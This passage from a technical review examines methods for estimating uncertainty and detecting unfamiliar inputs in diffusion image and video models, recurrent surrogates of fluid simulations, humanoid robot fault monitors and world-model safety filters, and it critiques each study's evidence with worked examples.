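| BayesDiff | 11.20 | 58.8% | 70.6% | 9.16 | 61.8% | 73.7% |
| Denoiser sensitivity | 11.39 | 58.8% | 70.7% | 9.20 | 61.8% | 73.5% |
| Generative uncertainty | 10.14 | 61.3% | 69.6% | 7.89 | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Realism | 9.76 | 68.0% | 66.3% | 8.24 | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Rarity | 10.09 | 65.0% | 67.7% | 8.37 | 67.2% | 67.8% |

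Selecting images by likelihood did worse than selecting them at random, because likelihood favoured simple images with clean backgrounds, as it also does for images the model did not generate. BayesDiff and denoiser sensitivity made little difference. Generative uncertainty clearly lowered the FID on both models, but realism still had much higher precision.

Uncertainty was also useful in combination with the other scores. On UViT, ranking images by uncertainty and realism together gave an FID of 7.60, compared with 8.26 for realism and rarity (lower is better). Realism and rarity carry much the same information because realistic images get low rarity scores (the correlation was −0.85). The correlation between uncertainty and realism was only −0.27.

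Comparing images in feature space seems essential. When Jazbec and colleagues compared them pixel by pixel, cluttered backgrounds got high uncertainty and plain ones got low uncertainty, much as with BayesDiff. A slight shift in a patch of grass changes thousands of pixel values without making the picture worse. Because it needs a feature space, the method depends on CLIP, and therefore on natural photographs. A hospital that wanted to check generated scans would need suitable features from another source.

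The experiment measures quality over sets of 10,000 images, so it doesn't show how many of the 2,000 rejected images were bad. Some classes have higher average uncertainty than others, and the filter removes more of their images, which probably explains the lower recall. This imbalance may also explain part of the gain in quality, if the model draws those classes badly. Within two classes, black swans and Tibetan terriers, the most uncertain of 128 images looked worse than the least uncertain, but that comparison was by eye.

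It is also unclear how much of the signal reflects limited training data. Small changes to the last layer alter the predicted noise at all 50 steps, and the images from some starting points may be sensitive to any such change. A useful control would be to make random changes of the same average size that are unrelated to what the training data leave uncertain.

With five altered copies, the method needs 250 network runs per image on top of the 50 for the image itself. One copy with 25 steps needs only 25 extra runs and still achieved an FID of 10.36 on ADM. The method also lowered the FID from 11.80 to 10.48 on a latent flow-matching model, which is closely related to diffusion models and uses a transformer as its network.

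### FLARE and the rest of the network

Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, argue that a last-layer approximation misses uncertainty about the features that layer receives, because the layer can only reweight them. Their method, FLARE, instead selects a random subset of parameters from all layers.

They start from the covariance of one denoising step, from x_t to the slightly less noisy x_{t−1}:

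Cov(x_{t−1} | x_t) ≈ s_t² I + b_t² J_t Σ J_tᵀ

The first term is the fresh noise that the sampler adds, with variance s_t². It would remain even if the parameters were known exactly. The second term is the epistemic part, where Σ is the covariance of the parameters, J_t describes how the predicted noise changes with each parameter, and b_t is a constant of the noise schedule. FLARE computes Σ by inverting the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the training data constrain the parameters.

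FLARE drops the first term and accumulates the second along the path to the finished sample:

C_{t−1} = a_t² C_t + b_t² J_t Σ J_tᵀ

The score is the sum of the variances in the final C. Unlike the method of Jazbec and colleagues, this requires only one generated sample, but calculating the derivatives takes a lot of computation.

Gupta and colleagues tested FLARE on small fully connected networks that generate artificial time series. "Sines" are noisy copies of a sine wave or its mirror image, "chirps" rise in frequency, and damped sines fade away. For each method, they kept the quarter or half of the samples with the lowest uncertainty and trained a classifier to tell these from training data. They measured how much filtering reduced the classifier's advantage over the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. For example, if accuracy fell from 70% before filtering to 55% after, the advantage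 fell from 20 percentage points to 5, a 75% reduction.

| Data | BayesDiff | Last layer only | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sines | 13% | 47% | 93% |
| Chirps | 42% | 59% | 74% |
| Damped sines | 10% | −19% | 85% |

The negative figure means that filtering made the samples easier to recognise as generated. (The paper's text gives 76% instead of 85% for FLARE on damped sines.) The chirp result is good evidence for spreading the parameters over the network, because FLARE did better there with only 4,412 parameters, fewer than half of the 10,320 in the last layer.

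Gupta and colleagues prove that the error from using a random subset of the parameters shrinks as the subset grows, but the proof needs at least as many sampled parameters as there are output values in the training set. The chirp dataset has 8,000 series of 80 values, or 640,000 outputs, far more than the network's 72,496 parameters. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover this experiment unless the Fisher information is computed from a very small part of the training data.

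FLARE's rule for accumulating uncertainty also does not account for how the denoiser responds to earlier errors. If the data are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the ideal denoising step multiplies x_t by √α_t on average, where α_t is 1 minus the variance of the noise added at step t. An earlier error therefore shrinks, but FLARE multiplies it by a_t = 1/√α_t, which makes it grow. Over steps whose α values multiply to 0.01, the variance due to an early error actually falls to a hundredth of its size, while FLARE's rule multiplies it by 100.

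Gupta and colleagues checked one omitted term and found that it changed the score by less than 0.03%. However, they computed the denoiser's response along the original path, so the check misses this effect. The score can still rank samples usefully, as the table shows, but it heavily weights the noisiest steps, and its size shouldn't be read as a variance. Jazbec and colleagues avoid the problem by running the sampler again with each set of weights.

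Gupta and colleagues also say that generative uncertainty, the earlier method, mixes parameter uncertainty with sampling noise. That is true of BayesDiff, but generative uncertainty fixes all the noise. Their objection to the last layer does apply to generative uncertainty, yet the method's last-layer score improved photographs on three models. FLARE has no results on images, and its last-layer baseline doesn't compare outputs in a semantic feature space. The case against last-layer methods has therefore been shown only for these small networks, and it is not known whether changing more layers would find more bad photographs.

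### Entropy under a detailed prompt

Altering parameters and generating again takes much more computation for video than for images. *How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) therefore uses only samples from an unaltered model. Its method, S-QUBED, needs no access to the network inside the model, so it could also work on commercial models. The paper tests it on Cosmos-Predict2, an open model from NVIDIA that first turns a prompt into an image and then turns the image into a video, but doesn't describe what type of network the model uses.

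A language model first rewrites the user's prompt as ten more detailed prompts. "A cat doing something" might become "a cat eating on a couch" or "a black cat jumping". The video model then generates ten videos for each. S-QUBED converts the prompts and videos into feature vectors, fits a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere to each group, and computes entropies:

total uncertainty = H(detailed prompt | user's prompt) + H(video | detailed prompt)

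Mei and colleagues call the first term aleatoric because it comes from the vagueness of the request, and the second epistemic because they attribute it to gaps in the model's knowledge.

The second label conflicts with the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data would remove. Suppose a detailed prompt describes a coin toss in every respect except the result. Even with unlimited training data, a model should show heads half the time, so 1 bit of entropy would remain. S-QUBED would count that bit as epistemic. The usual split for an ensemble would count it as aleatoric and measure epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement between models, which S-QUBED can't measure because it uses only one model.

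The "epistemic" term can also be too low. The paper opens with a model that was prompted for a video of "Jeff Einstein" and generated one of Albert Einstein. If the model made the same mistake in all ten videos, they would be very similar and the term would be low, although the model plainly lacks information about who Jeff Einstein is.

The two terms add up to the joint entropy of the video and the detailed prompt, which is larger than the entropy of the video alone unless the prompt can be determined exactly from the video. Suppose the language model writes two equally likely rewordings of the same request, and both lead to the same two equally likely videos. The entropy of the video is 1 bit, but the formula gives 2 bits because it also counts uncertainty about the wording, which has no effect on the video.

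Mei and colleagues compared uncertainty with accuracy, which they measured by the similarity of CLIP features between each generated video and a real one. Total uncertainty was negatively correlated with accuracy on both datasets, at a confidence level of 99% on Panda-70M and 89.9% on VidGen-1M. To test each term separately, they used samples in which the other term was low. The correlations were again negative, but only the "epistemic" one on Panda-70M passed the usual 95% threshold.

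The choice of accuracy measure further weakens this evidence. Mei and colleagues picked CLIP similarity over three alternatives because it fell most reliably as prompts became vaguer, in a trial with ten prompts from Panda-70M. A correlation with accuracy also can't justify the labels. A generated video can differ from the one real video because the model lacks relevant knowledge or because the prompt allowed many good answers. A better test would be to add training videos of an unfamiliar subject and check whether the second term falls. The term might even rise, since a model newly trained on videos of lions could show them in more ways.

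### Predicting where a robot video is wrong

C3, from the same group (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025, *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*), trains a video model to predict what a robot's camera will see, given the current view and the robot's planned movements. Alongside it, C3 trains a small transformer, called a probe, to predict where the video will be wrong. C3 doesn't try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

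The video model is a diffusion transformer with 49 layers that works on compressed video. The paper calls the compressor a VQ-VAE, but the experiments use the one from Stable Video Diffusion, whose latent values are continuous. The probe takes as input the features in the video model's second-to-last layer. For every latent value, it outputs a probability q that the error is below a threshold. One version lets the user choose the threshold. Training the probe doesn't affect the video model.

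One of the training losses is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the predicted probability that a value is accurate, and y is 1 if it was accurate and 0 if not. The average loss is lowest when q matches how often the values are accurate. If a kind of patch is accurate 70% of the time, predicting 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.21, while predicting 0.9 or 0.5 gives 0.25. The probe needs no repeated sampling, and it produces a map of uncertain regions instead of one number per video. In one example, the model hallucinated a carrot in the robot's gripper, and the map marked the area as uncertain.

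The map also marks areas hidden behind the robot's arm, where even a perfect model couldn't know what will appear. The probe therefore predicts error from any cause. This is often what a robot's user needs, but a low q doesn't show that the model lacks training data.

On DROID, a varied collection of robot recordings, the expected calibration error was 0.073. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful map. If 80% of all patches are accurate, a probe that always outputs 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but can't locate any errors. Mei and colleagues also measured the correlation between confidence and the size of the error, where −1 would be ideal. It was −0.149 on DROID. On Bridge, a smaller collection, it was −0.373 for a probe with one fixed threshold and −0.172 for the version with a choice of thresholds.

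They also compared C3 with the spread of repeated samples from the video model, which they call an approximate ensemble although it uses only one network. The spread had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, slightly stronger than C3's −0.36, but C3 takes less computation. This fits the example of the two skies. A single recorded future can differ from the prediction because of real randomness or because of gaps in what the model has learned, so a measure that includes the variety the model has learned to generate can predict the error well and still reveal little about those gaps.

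To test unfamiliar conditions, Mei and colleagues recorded 50 movements of a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, ten each with strange background objects, coloured lighting, extra clutter, new objects to grasp, and a towel or toy attached to the gripper. Under extreme lighting, the video model gradually recoloured the scene to look like its training data, and the probe marked the recoloured areas. The expected calibration error over these scenes was about 0.10, so the probabilities remained fairly well calibrated.

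Mei and colleagues describe this as out-of-distribution detection, but they report no AUROC or other measure of how well confidence separates unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones. Their result shows that the probe can often locate errors in unfamiliar scenes, which is arguably more useful to a robot than a warning that the scene is new. The training loss encourages calibration only on data like the training set, and ten recordings per condition are too few to show how far calibration extends beyond such data. Calibration also depends on how the video is generated. When the researchers produced the confidence maps with diffusion forcing, which gives each frame its own noise level, the calibration error rose to 0.33, mostly because the probe was underconfident. They also warn that a model that sees only a short history of frames may lose track of uncertain regions as the video goes on.

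## Recurrent networks on simulations and robots

Video models predict what a robot's camera will see. A robot also produces joint angles, speeds and other sensor readings, which a much smaller network can process in real time. Researchers often use recurrent networks to model these readings and the changing state of physical simulations.

A recurrent network reads one time step after another and carries along a summary of the past, the hidden state. The simplest kind updates it by

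h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)

Here x_t is the new observation and h_{t−1} is the previous hidden state. The network learns W, U and b and uses the same values at every step. The two most common designs, the LSTM and the GRU, add gates. These are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state is kept. If a gate stays at 0.9, about 12% of an old value is left after 20 steps.

### A mean and a variance for the next observation

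To express uncertainty, the network turns its hidden state into a mean μ and a variance σ² for each value y of the next observation. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood,

½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

A larger variance reduces the penalty for errors but raises the first term. If the squared error after a certain kind of history averages 4, the loss is lowest at σ² = 4. The network therefore learns how much observations vary after histories like those in its training data. The learned variance combines aleatoric uncertainty with any error that the network is too simple to avoid.

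The loss does not constrain the network's predictions on histories unlike those in the training data. A network trained on a robot that walks on concrete need not predict a large variance on ice. Once the robot slips, however, the observation can reveal the problem. A joint angle five standard deviations from its predicted mean raises the negative log-likelihood by 12.5 nats compared with an angle at the mean. A monitor can therefore use the likelihood even if the predicted variance is wrong about unfamiliar states, although the likelihood, unlike the variance, is available only after the event.

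### Ensembles and dropout masks

An ensemble of recurrent networks adds epistemic uncertainty in the usual way, with a separate hidden state for each member.

Dropout needs more care in recurrent networks, because the same weights act at every step. Earlier researchers had found that dropping different recurrent units at each step adds noise that builds up over a long sequence, so they applied dropout only to inputs and outputs. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat the weights as unknown but fixed, so each plausible set of weights has to account for the whole sequence. Their method therefore drops the same units at every step, including recurrent ones. As in ordinary Monte Carlo dropout, each run at test time drops a new random set of units.

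Suppose each mask shifts a robot's predicted movement per step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. With one mask per run, the predicted positions after 100 steps have a standard deviation of 10 mm. Drawing a new mask at every step reduces this to 1 mm because the shifts partly cancel, which understates the uncertainty in the robot's position.

Gal and Ghahramani found that the method improved accuracy on text, but they did not test whether it could detect unfamiliar inputs. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) reports little practical difference between shared and changing masks in LSTMs. The example suggests that the choice could still matter for long forecasts.

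### When predictions become inputs

To look more than one step ahead, a recurrent network takes its own prediction as the next input. Such a forecast is called a rollout, and each error in it affects everything that follows. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a and adds independent noise with variance 1. The variance of the error then follows

v_{t+1} = a² v_t + 1

With a = 0.9, old errors fade and the variance settles at 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3. With a = 1.1, the variance reaches about 211 after 20 steps and keeps growing.

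A detection threshold set for one-step forecasts rejects too many ordinary forecasts later in the rollout. Accepting errors up to 1.96 keeps 95% of ordinary one-step forecasts, but at step 20 the same threshold rejects 39% of ordinary forecasts with a = 0.9 and 89% with a = 1.1. With a = 1.1, keeping 95% at step 20 requires a threshold of 28.5, which would miss a first-step error twenty times the normal size. The threshold must therefore depend on the number of steps, and often on the state as well, since a robot about to fall amplifies small errors that a standing robot dampens.

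Ensembles do not remove this difficulty. If every member makes the same error of 0.5 at each step and a = 1.1, the error grows to about 29 after 20 steps, but the members' predictions remain identical.

### Five methods on a molecular flow simulation

Some fluid simulations track individual molecules in a small region and use ordinary flow equations everywhere else. The molecular part takes a lot of computation, so a neural network, called a surrogate, can replace it. The surrogate must include a way of detecting flows unlike its training data, so that the software can return to the molecular simulation for them.

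*Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autoencoder–RNN Surrogate* (Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of estimating a surrogate model's epistemic uncertainty to detect out-of-distribution inputs. In the surrogate, a convolutional autoencoder compresses the velocities in a small box of fluid to 256 numbers, and a recurrent network predicts how these numbers change. The training data came from a Kármán vortex street, the regular pattern of swirls behind a cylinder in a stream.

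The ensemble had six members. Monte Carlo dropout used a rate of only 0.001 because higher rates reduced accuracy. The Laplace approximation covered at most 30 of the last layer's parameters.

A Gaussian process bases its uncertainty on distance from the training points, measured here in the autoencoder's compressed space. With one training point, a signal variance of 1 and the length scale of 10 that Ebert and colleagues chose, the variance at distance d is 1 − exp(−d²/100), which is 0.22 at distance 5 and 0.98 at distance 20. Beyond that it hardly changes, so the score can't rank very distant inputs.

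Evidential deep learning trains one network to output a mean, a variance and a number that acts like a count of the observations supporting the prediction. The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by this count. An extra loss term penalizes a high count where the error is large, but the training data includes no unfamiliar flows, for which the count should be low.

The first test set came from parts of the same vortex street where the swirls had decayed. The second was Couette flow, the steady flow between two plates, in which velocity changes evenly from one plate to the other. The third was random noise in a similar range of values. The table gives the AUROCs for the autoencoder alone and for three methods in the full surrogate.

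| Method | Decayed swirls | Couette flow | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, autoencoder | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ensemble, autoencoder | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential, autoencoder | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Dropout, autoencoder | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
| Laplace, autoencoder | 0.485 | 0.004 | 0.683 |
| Gaussian process, full surrogate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential, full surrogate | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.999 |
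| Ensemble, full surrogate | 0.541 | 0.574 | 0.720 |

The ensemble drops from second place to last of the three when the recurrent network is added. Ebert and colleagues trained all the recurrent networks on the output of a single autoencoder, then paired them with different autoencoders. Two autoencoders can use the same 256 numbers for quite different flows, so the pairs probably disagreed even about familiar flows. When the researchers varied only one part of the surrogate, varying the autoencoder produced much more uncertainty than varying the recurrent network. They suggest training each recurrent network with its own autoencoder. Until someone tries this, the poor result is evidence only against ensembles with mismatched pairs.

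The Laplace score of 0.004 means that the method assigned almost every Couette flow less uncertainty than the familiar flows. (The paper's text gives about 0.04, which supports the same conclusion.) Ebert and colleagues attribute the method's weakness to its crude approximation. The way it measures uncertainty may also contribute, because a last-layer variance is a weighted sum of squared features. If the smooth Couette flow produces small features, its variance is small too. Density models similarly give plain images high likelihoods.

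The Gaussian process's perfect scores are too favourable because Ebert and colleagues chose its kernel and length scale partly by how well they separated the unfamiliar datasets. A user who doesn't know what will go wrong can't do this. The Gaussian process also scored Couette flow as more unfamiliar than pure noise. A surrogate might predict such a simple flow quite well, in which case flagging it would only waste computing time.

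The settings also limit what we can conclude about dropout and Laplace from the ranking. At a dropout rate of 0.001, a layer of 1,000 units loses one unit per pass on average, so predictions can hardly differ between passes. Each dataset had only five runs. Comparing five scores with five others gives a multiple of 0.04 if no scores tie, so a figure such as 0.615 presumably comes from scoring single time steps. Neighbouring steps are alike, so small differences in the table mean little.

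The Gaussian process and evidential learning both ran faster than the ensemble, but the evidential network had the largest prediction errors. Distance in the compressed space is the most promising score for this surrogate. The published results are averages over time, so they don't show how well this score works late in a long rollout.

### RAPT on a humanoid robot

A monitor that receives a real observation at every step avoids the errors that build up in a rollout. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. It learns from simulated recordings of normal behaviour and runs alongside the robot's controller 50 times a second.

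RAPT's GRU combines the sensor history into a hidden state. A decoder outputs a mean and a variance for every sensor channel, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood. For most tasks, the network reconstructs the current observation through a narrow bottleneck, with added noise to discourage copying. For walking at a set speed, it instead predicts the current observation from the previous one and the robot's last action.

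The learned variance is aleatoric, as Munn and colleagues acknowledge. It makes deviations comparable, so that an error of 2 degrees counts more in a steady joint than in one that varies a lot. RAPT raises an alarm if the negative log-likelihood of the actual observation in any channel exceeds the highest value in a calibration recording by more than five standard deviations. A second alarm applies the same test to the average over channels, with a margin of three standard deviations.

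Checking channels separately matters because most faults affect only a few. If one of 100 channels is ten standard deviations off, its negative log-likelihood rises by 50 nats, but the average rises by only 0.5. In the ablations, using the largest single-channel value instead of the average improved detection more than any other design choice, including the recurrent connections.

Frequent checks make false alarms a serious problem. A ten-minute run has 30,000 steps. If false alarms were independent and occurred once in 30,000 steps on average, 63% of normal ten-minute runs would contain at least one. Munn and colleagues therefore counted false alarms per run. In simulation, they measured the share of faults detected when 0.5% of normal runs triggered a false alarm, across four tasks and 15 kinds of fault.

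The table compares RAPT with three other detectors. An isolation forest measures how easily random splits separate a reading from the rest, and Deep SVDD measures its distance from a centre in a learned feature space. An LSTM-VAE is a variational autoencoder with recurrent layers. The range check flags readings outside their normal limits.

| Detector | Simulation, detector only | Simulation, with range check | Robot, faulty runs detected | Robot, false alarms |
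|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 18% | 34% | 16 of 63 | 2 of 15 |
| Deep SVDD | 14% | 34% | 18 of 63 | 9 of 15 |
| LSTM-VAE | 32% | 38% | 18 of 63 | 2 of 15 |
| RAPT | 75% | 72% | 54 of 63 | 1 of 15 |

On the robot, adding the range check let RAPT detect two more faulty runs without raising any more false alarms. The faults included pushes, extra weight, delayed signals and failed motors. The LSTM-VAE is also recurrent, so recurrence alone can't explain why RAPT did better.

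The robot trials are good evidence that RAPT detects many real faults, but they can't confirm a very low false alarm rate. One false alarm in 15 normal runs is consistent with a true rate from 0.2% to 32%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 normal runs without an alarm. The false alarm occurred in one of the longest runs, which lasted ten minutes.

The data RAPT treats as familiar depends on the recording used to calibrate it. With thresholds set in simulation, it flags differences between the simulated and the real robot, which helped the researchers find badly tuned wrist controllers. With thresholds set from three one-minute runs of the real robot, it treats such permanent differences as normal and flags only new ones. A fault already present during those runs could therefore go undetected.

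### A world model that ignores the steering

RAPT compares the present with normal behaviour, but a robot that plans ahead must also judge actions it hasn't taken yet. Recurrent state-space models, often called world models, do this by encoding camera images as a compact state z, carrying a recurrent memory, and predicting the next state from z and a proposed control u. They are trained to maximise an evidence lower bound, like variational autoencoders.

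Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, compared three ways to score a proposed control:

- Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far the predicted next state lies from the next states predicted for the training data.
- The flow score carries the predicted next state to a Gaussian and measures how unlikely the result is there. It leaves out the volume term, so it is not a true likelihood.
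- Ensemble disagreement comes from ten networks trained to imitate the world model. They can disagree about what the world model would predict, but they have no separate information about what the robot would do.

All three depend on the world model's own predictions, and Yu and colleagues show how this can hide an error. They trained a model on simulated, collision-free drives past an obstacle. Close to the obstacle, the recordings contain only the few steering commands that are safe there. The model therefore learns little about the effect of steering where it matters most, and predicts nearly the same next state for a safe turn and a dangerous one.

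For example, suppose changing the steering by one unit moves the true next state by 1 but the predicted next state by only 0.2. For the recorded command, the prediction error is 0.1 and the OOD score is 0.5 below the threshold. If the score rises by no more than the predicted state moves, changing the steering by 2 units raises the score by at most 0.4, so the detector accepts the new command. But the prediction is then wrong by at least 2 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.5. Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

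The remedy adds a penalty during training if the predicted state responds too weakly to the control. The penalty applies only where training data are plentiful. It forces some response but doesn't ensure the response is correct.

The scores were tested with a controller that chose random commands, and any command whose score was above the threshold was replaced. The table gives the share of drives without a collision, out of 200 simulated and 50 real drives.

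| Score | Simulation, ordinary model | Simulation, with penalty | Robot, ordinary model | Robot, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 60% | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Flow | 91% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Ensemble | 38% | 44% | 15% | 75% |

The flow score was the best in every column. It takes the proposed control as a direct input, so an unusual command can change the score even if it barely changes the predicted state. In the simulation, the ensemble's disagreement sometimes fell as the steering moved further from the recorded commands, because its members made the same mistake. On the real robot, the ensemble used a different filter that looks many steps ahead, so its results there are not directly comparable. The flow score's gain on the robot was only five drives.

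### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Yu and colleagues set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which requires no assumption about the score's distribution. They compute the score for n held-out familiar examples, sort the scores in ascending order, and set the threshold to the value at position (n + 1)α, rounded up, where α is the share of familiar inputs to accept. With 99 examples and α = 0.9, the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

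The proof assumes that the new input is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new input's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time.

Exchangeability fails once the robot's policy, the rule for choosing its actions, changes. A new policy leads the robot to different states, and a planner searches for controls that the model predicts will work well, which may include controls for which the prediction is wrong. The detector also changes the data, because blocking an action leads to a different next state. These changes don't necessarily raise the false alarm rate, but the guarantee no longer bounds it.

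The guarantee also applies only to the average over all familiar inputs. If a fifth of those inputs are difficult, a detector could accept only 60% of them and 97.5% of the rest and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee doesn't limit how many unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts, so even a score drawn at random, with an AUROC of 0.5, would satisfy it.

Calibrating on whole runs, using only the highest score from each, solves part of the problem. The threshold then accounts for repeated checks and growing errors, provided that the policy and run length stay the same. But a false alarm rate of 0.5% per run requires at least 199 calibration runs. With fewer, the formula gives an infinite threshold. RAPT had three runs, which helps explain why Munn and colleagues chose a rule without a guarantee.

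Yu and colleagues varied α in a separate task, in which a robot arm pulls the middle block from a stack. At α = 0.9, the model with the penalty failed in 4.7% of 1,000 trials and left 5.3% unfinished. The stricter α = 0.8 hardly changed the failure rate, at 4.6%, but left 15.7% unfinished. The conformal proof doesn't determine what share of familiar inputs to accept, so that share has to be chosen on practical grounds.

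### Recurrent networks and transformers on the same series

*Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues, 2024) predicts deaths in intensive care from 48 hours of measurements. Its results list both recurrent networks (LSTMs) and transformers, but all its uncertainty estimates come from transformers. The LSTMs are earlier models included only to compare accuracy, so the paper doesn't show which kind of network gives better uncertainty estimates for continuous series.

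Their study combined 33 transformers in an ensemble and measured disagreement by mutual information. Discarding the half of the patients with the most disagreement raised the AUROC for predicting death by 0.056. But disagreement was highest for patients with uncertain outcomes, partly because the softmax compresses differences between logits when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Increasing the gap between two logits from 0 to 1 raises the larger one's probability from 0.5 to 0.73, while increasing it from 5 to 6 raises the probability only from 0.993 to 0.998.

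When Lindenmeyer and colleagues ranked disagreement only among patients with similar predicted risks, the gain fell to 0.014. For a transformer with two Bayesian layers, which have a probability distribution for each weight, the gain fell from 0.037 to 0.002. They conclude that neither method can reliably recognise unfamiliar patients. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the test patients came from the same collection as the training patients. If there was little epistemic uncertainty to find, even a good method would have gained little.

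Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *TS-OOD*. They trained an LSTM, a transformer and a one-dimensional ResNet on 13 time-series datasets, such as hand movements and traffic measurements. Each network learned half of the classes, and the other half served as OOD data. With the same detectors, the LSTM was clearly the worst of the three, and the ResNet was slightly better than the transformer on average. Most detectors, including those based on logits, were unreliable. Methods that model the features of the training data did better, as they had on the sorting machine.

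This is weak evidence against recurrent networks in general. Ten of the 13 collections have fewer than 300 training series, even before half the classes are removed, and the LSTM may just have been a worse classifier. The test also measures detection of unseen classes, which is a different task from judging a forecast or monitoring a robot.

*On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) tests several uncertainty methods on both LSTMs and transformers, but on text. Apart from dropout, it uses different methods for the two kinds of network, so it is hard to tell whether differences in the results come from the network or the method.

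No one seems to have fairly compared the uncertainty estimates of recurrent networks and transformers on continuous series. A fair comparison would need to use networks of similar size and accuracy, apply the same uncertainty methods to both, and report results separately for single steps and long rollouts.
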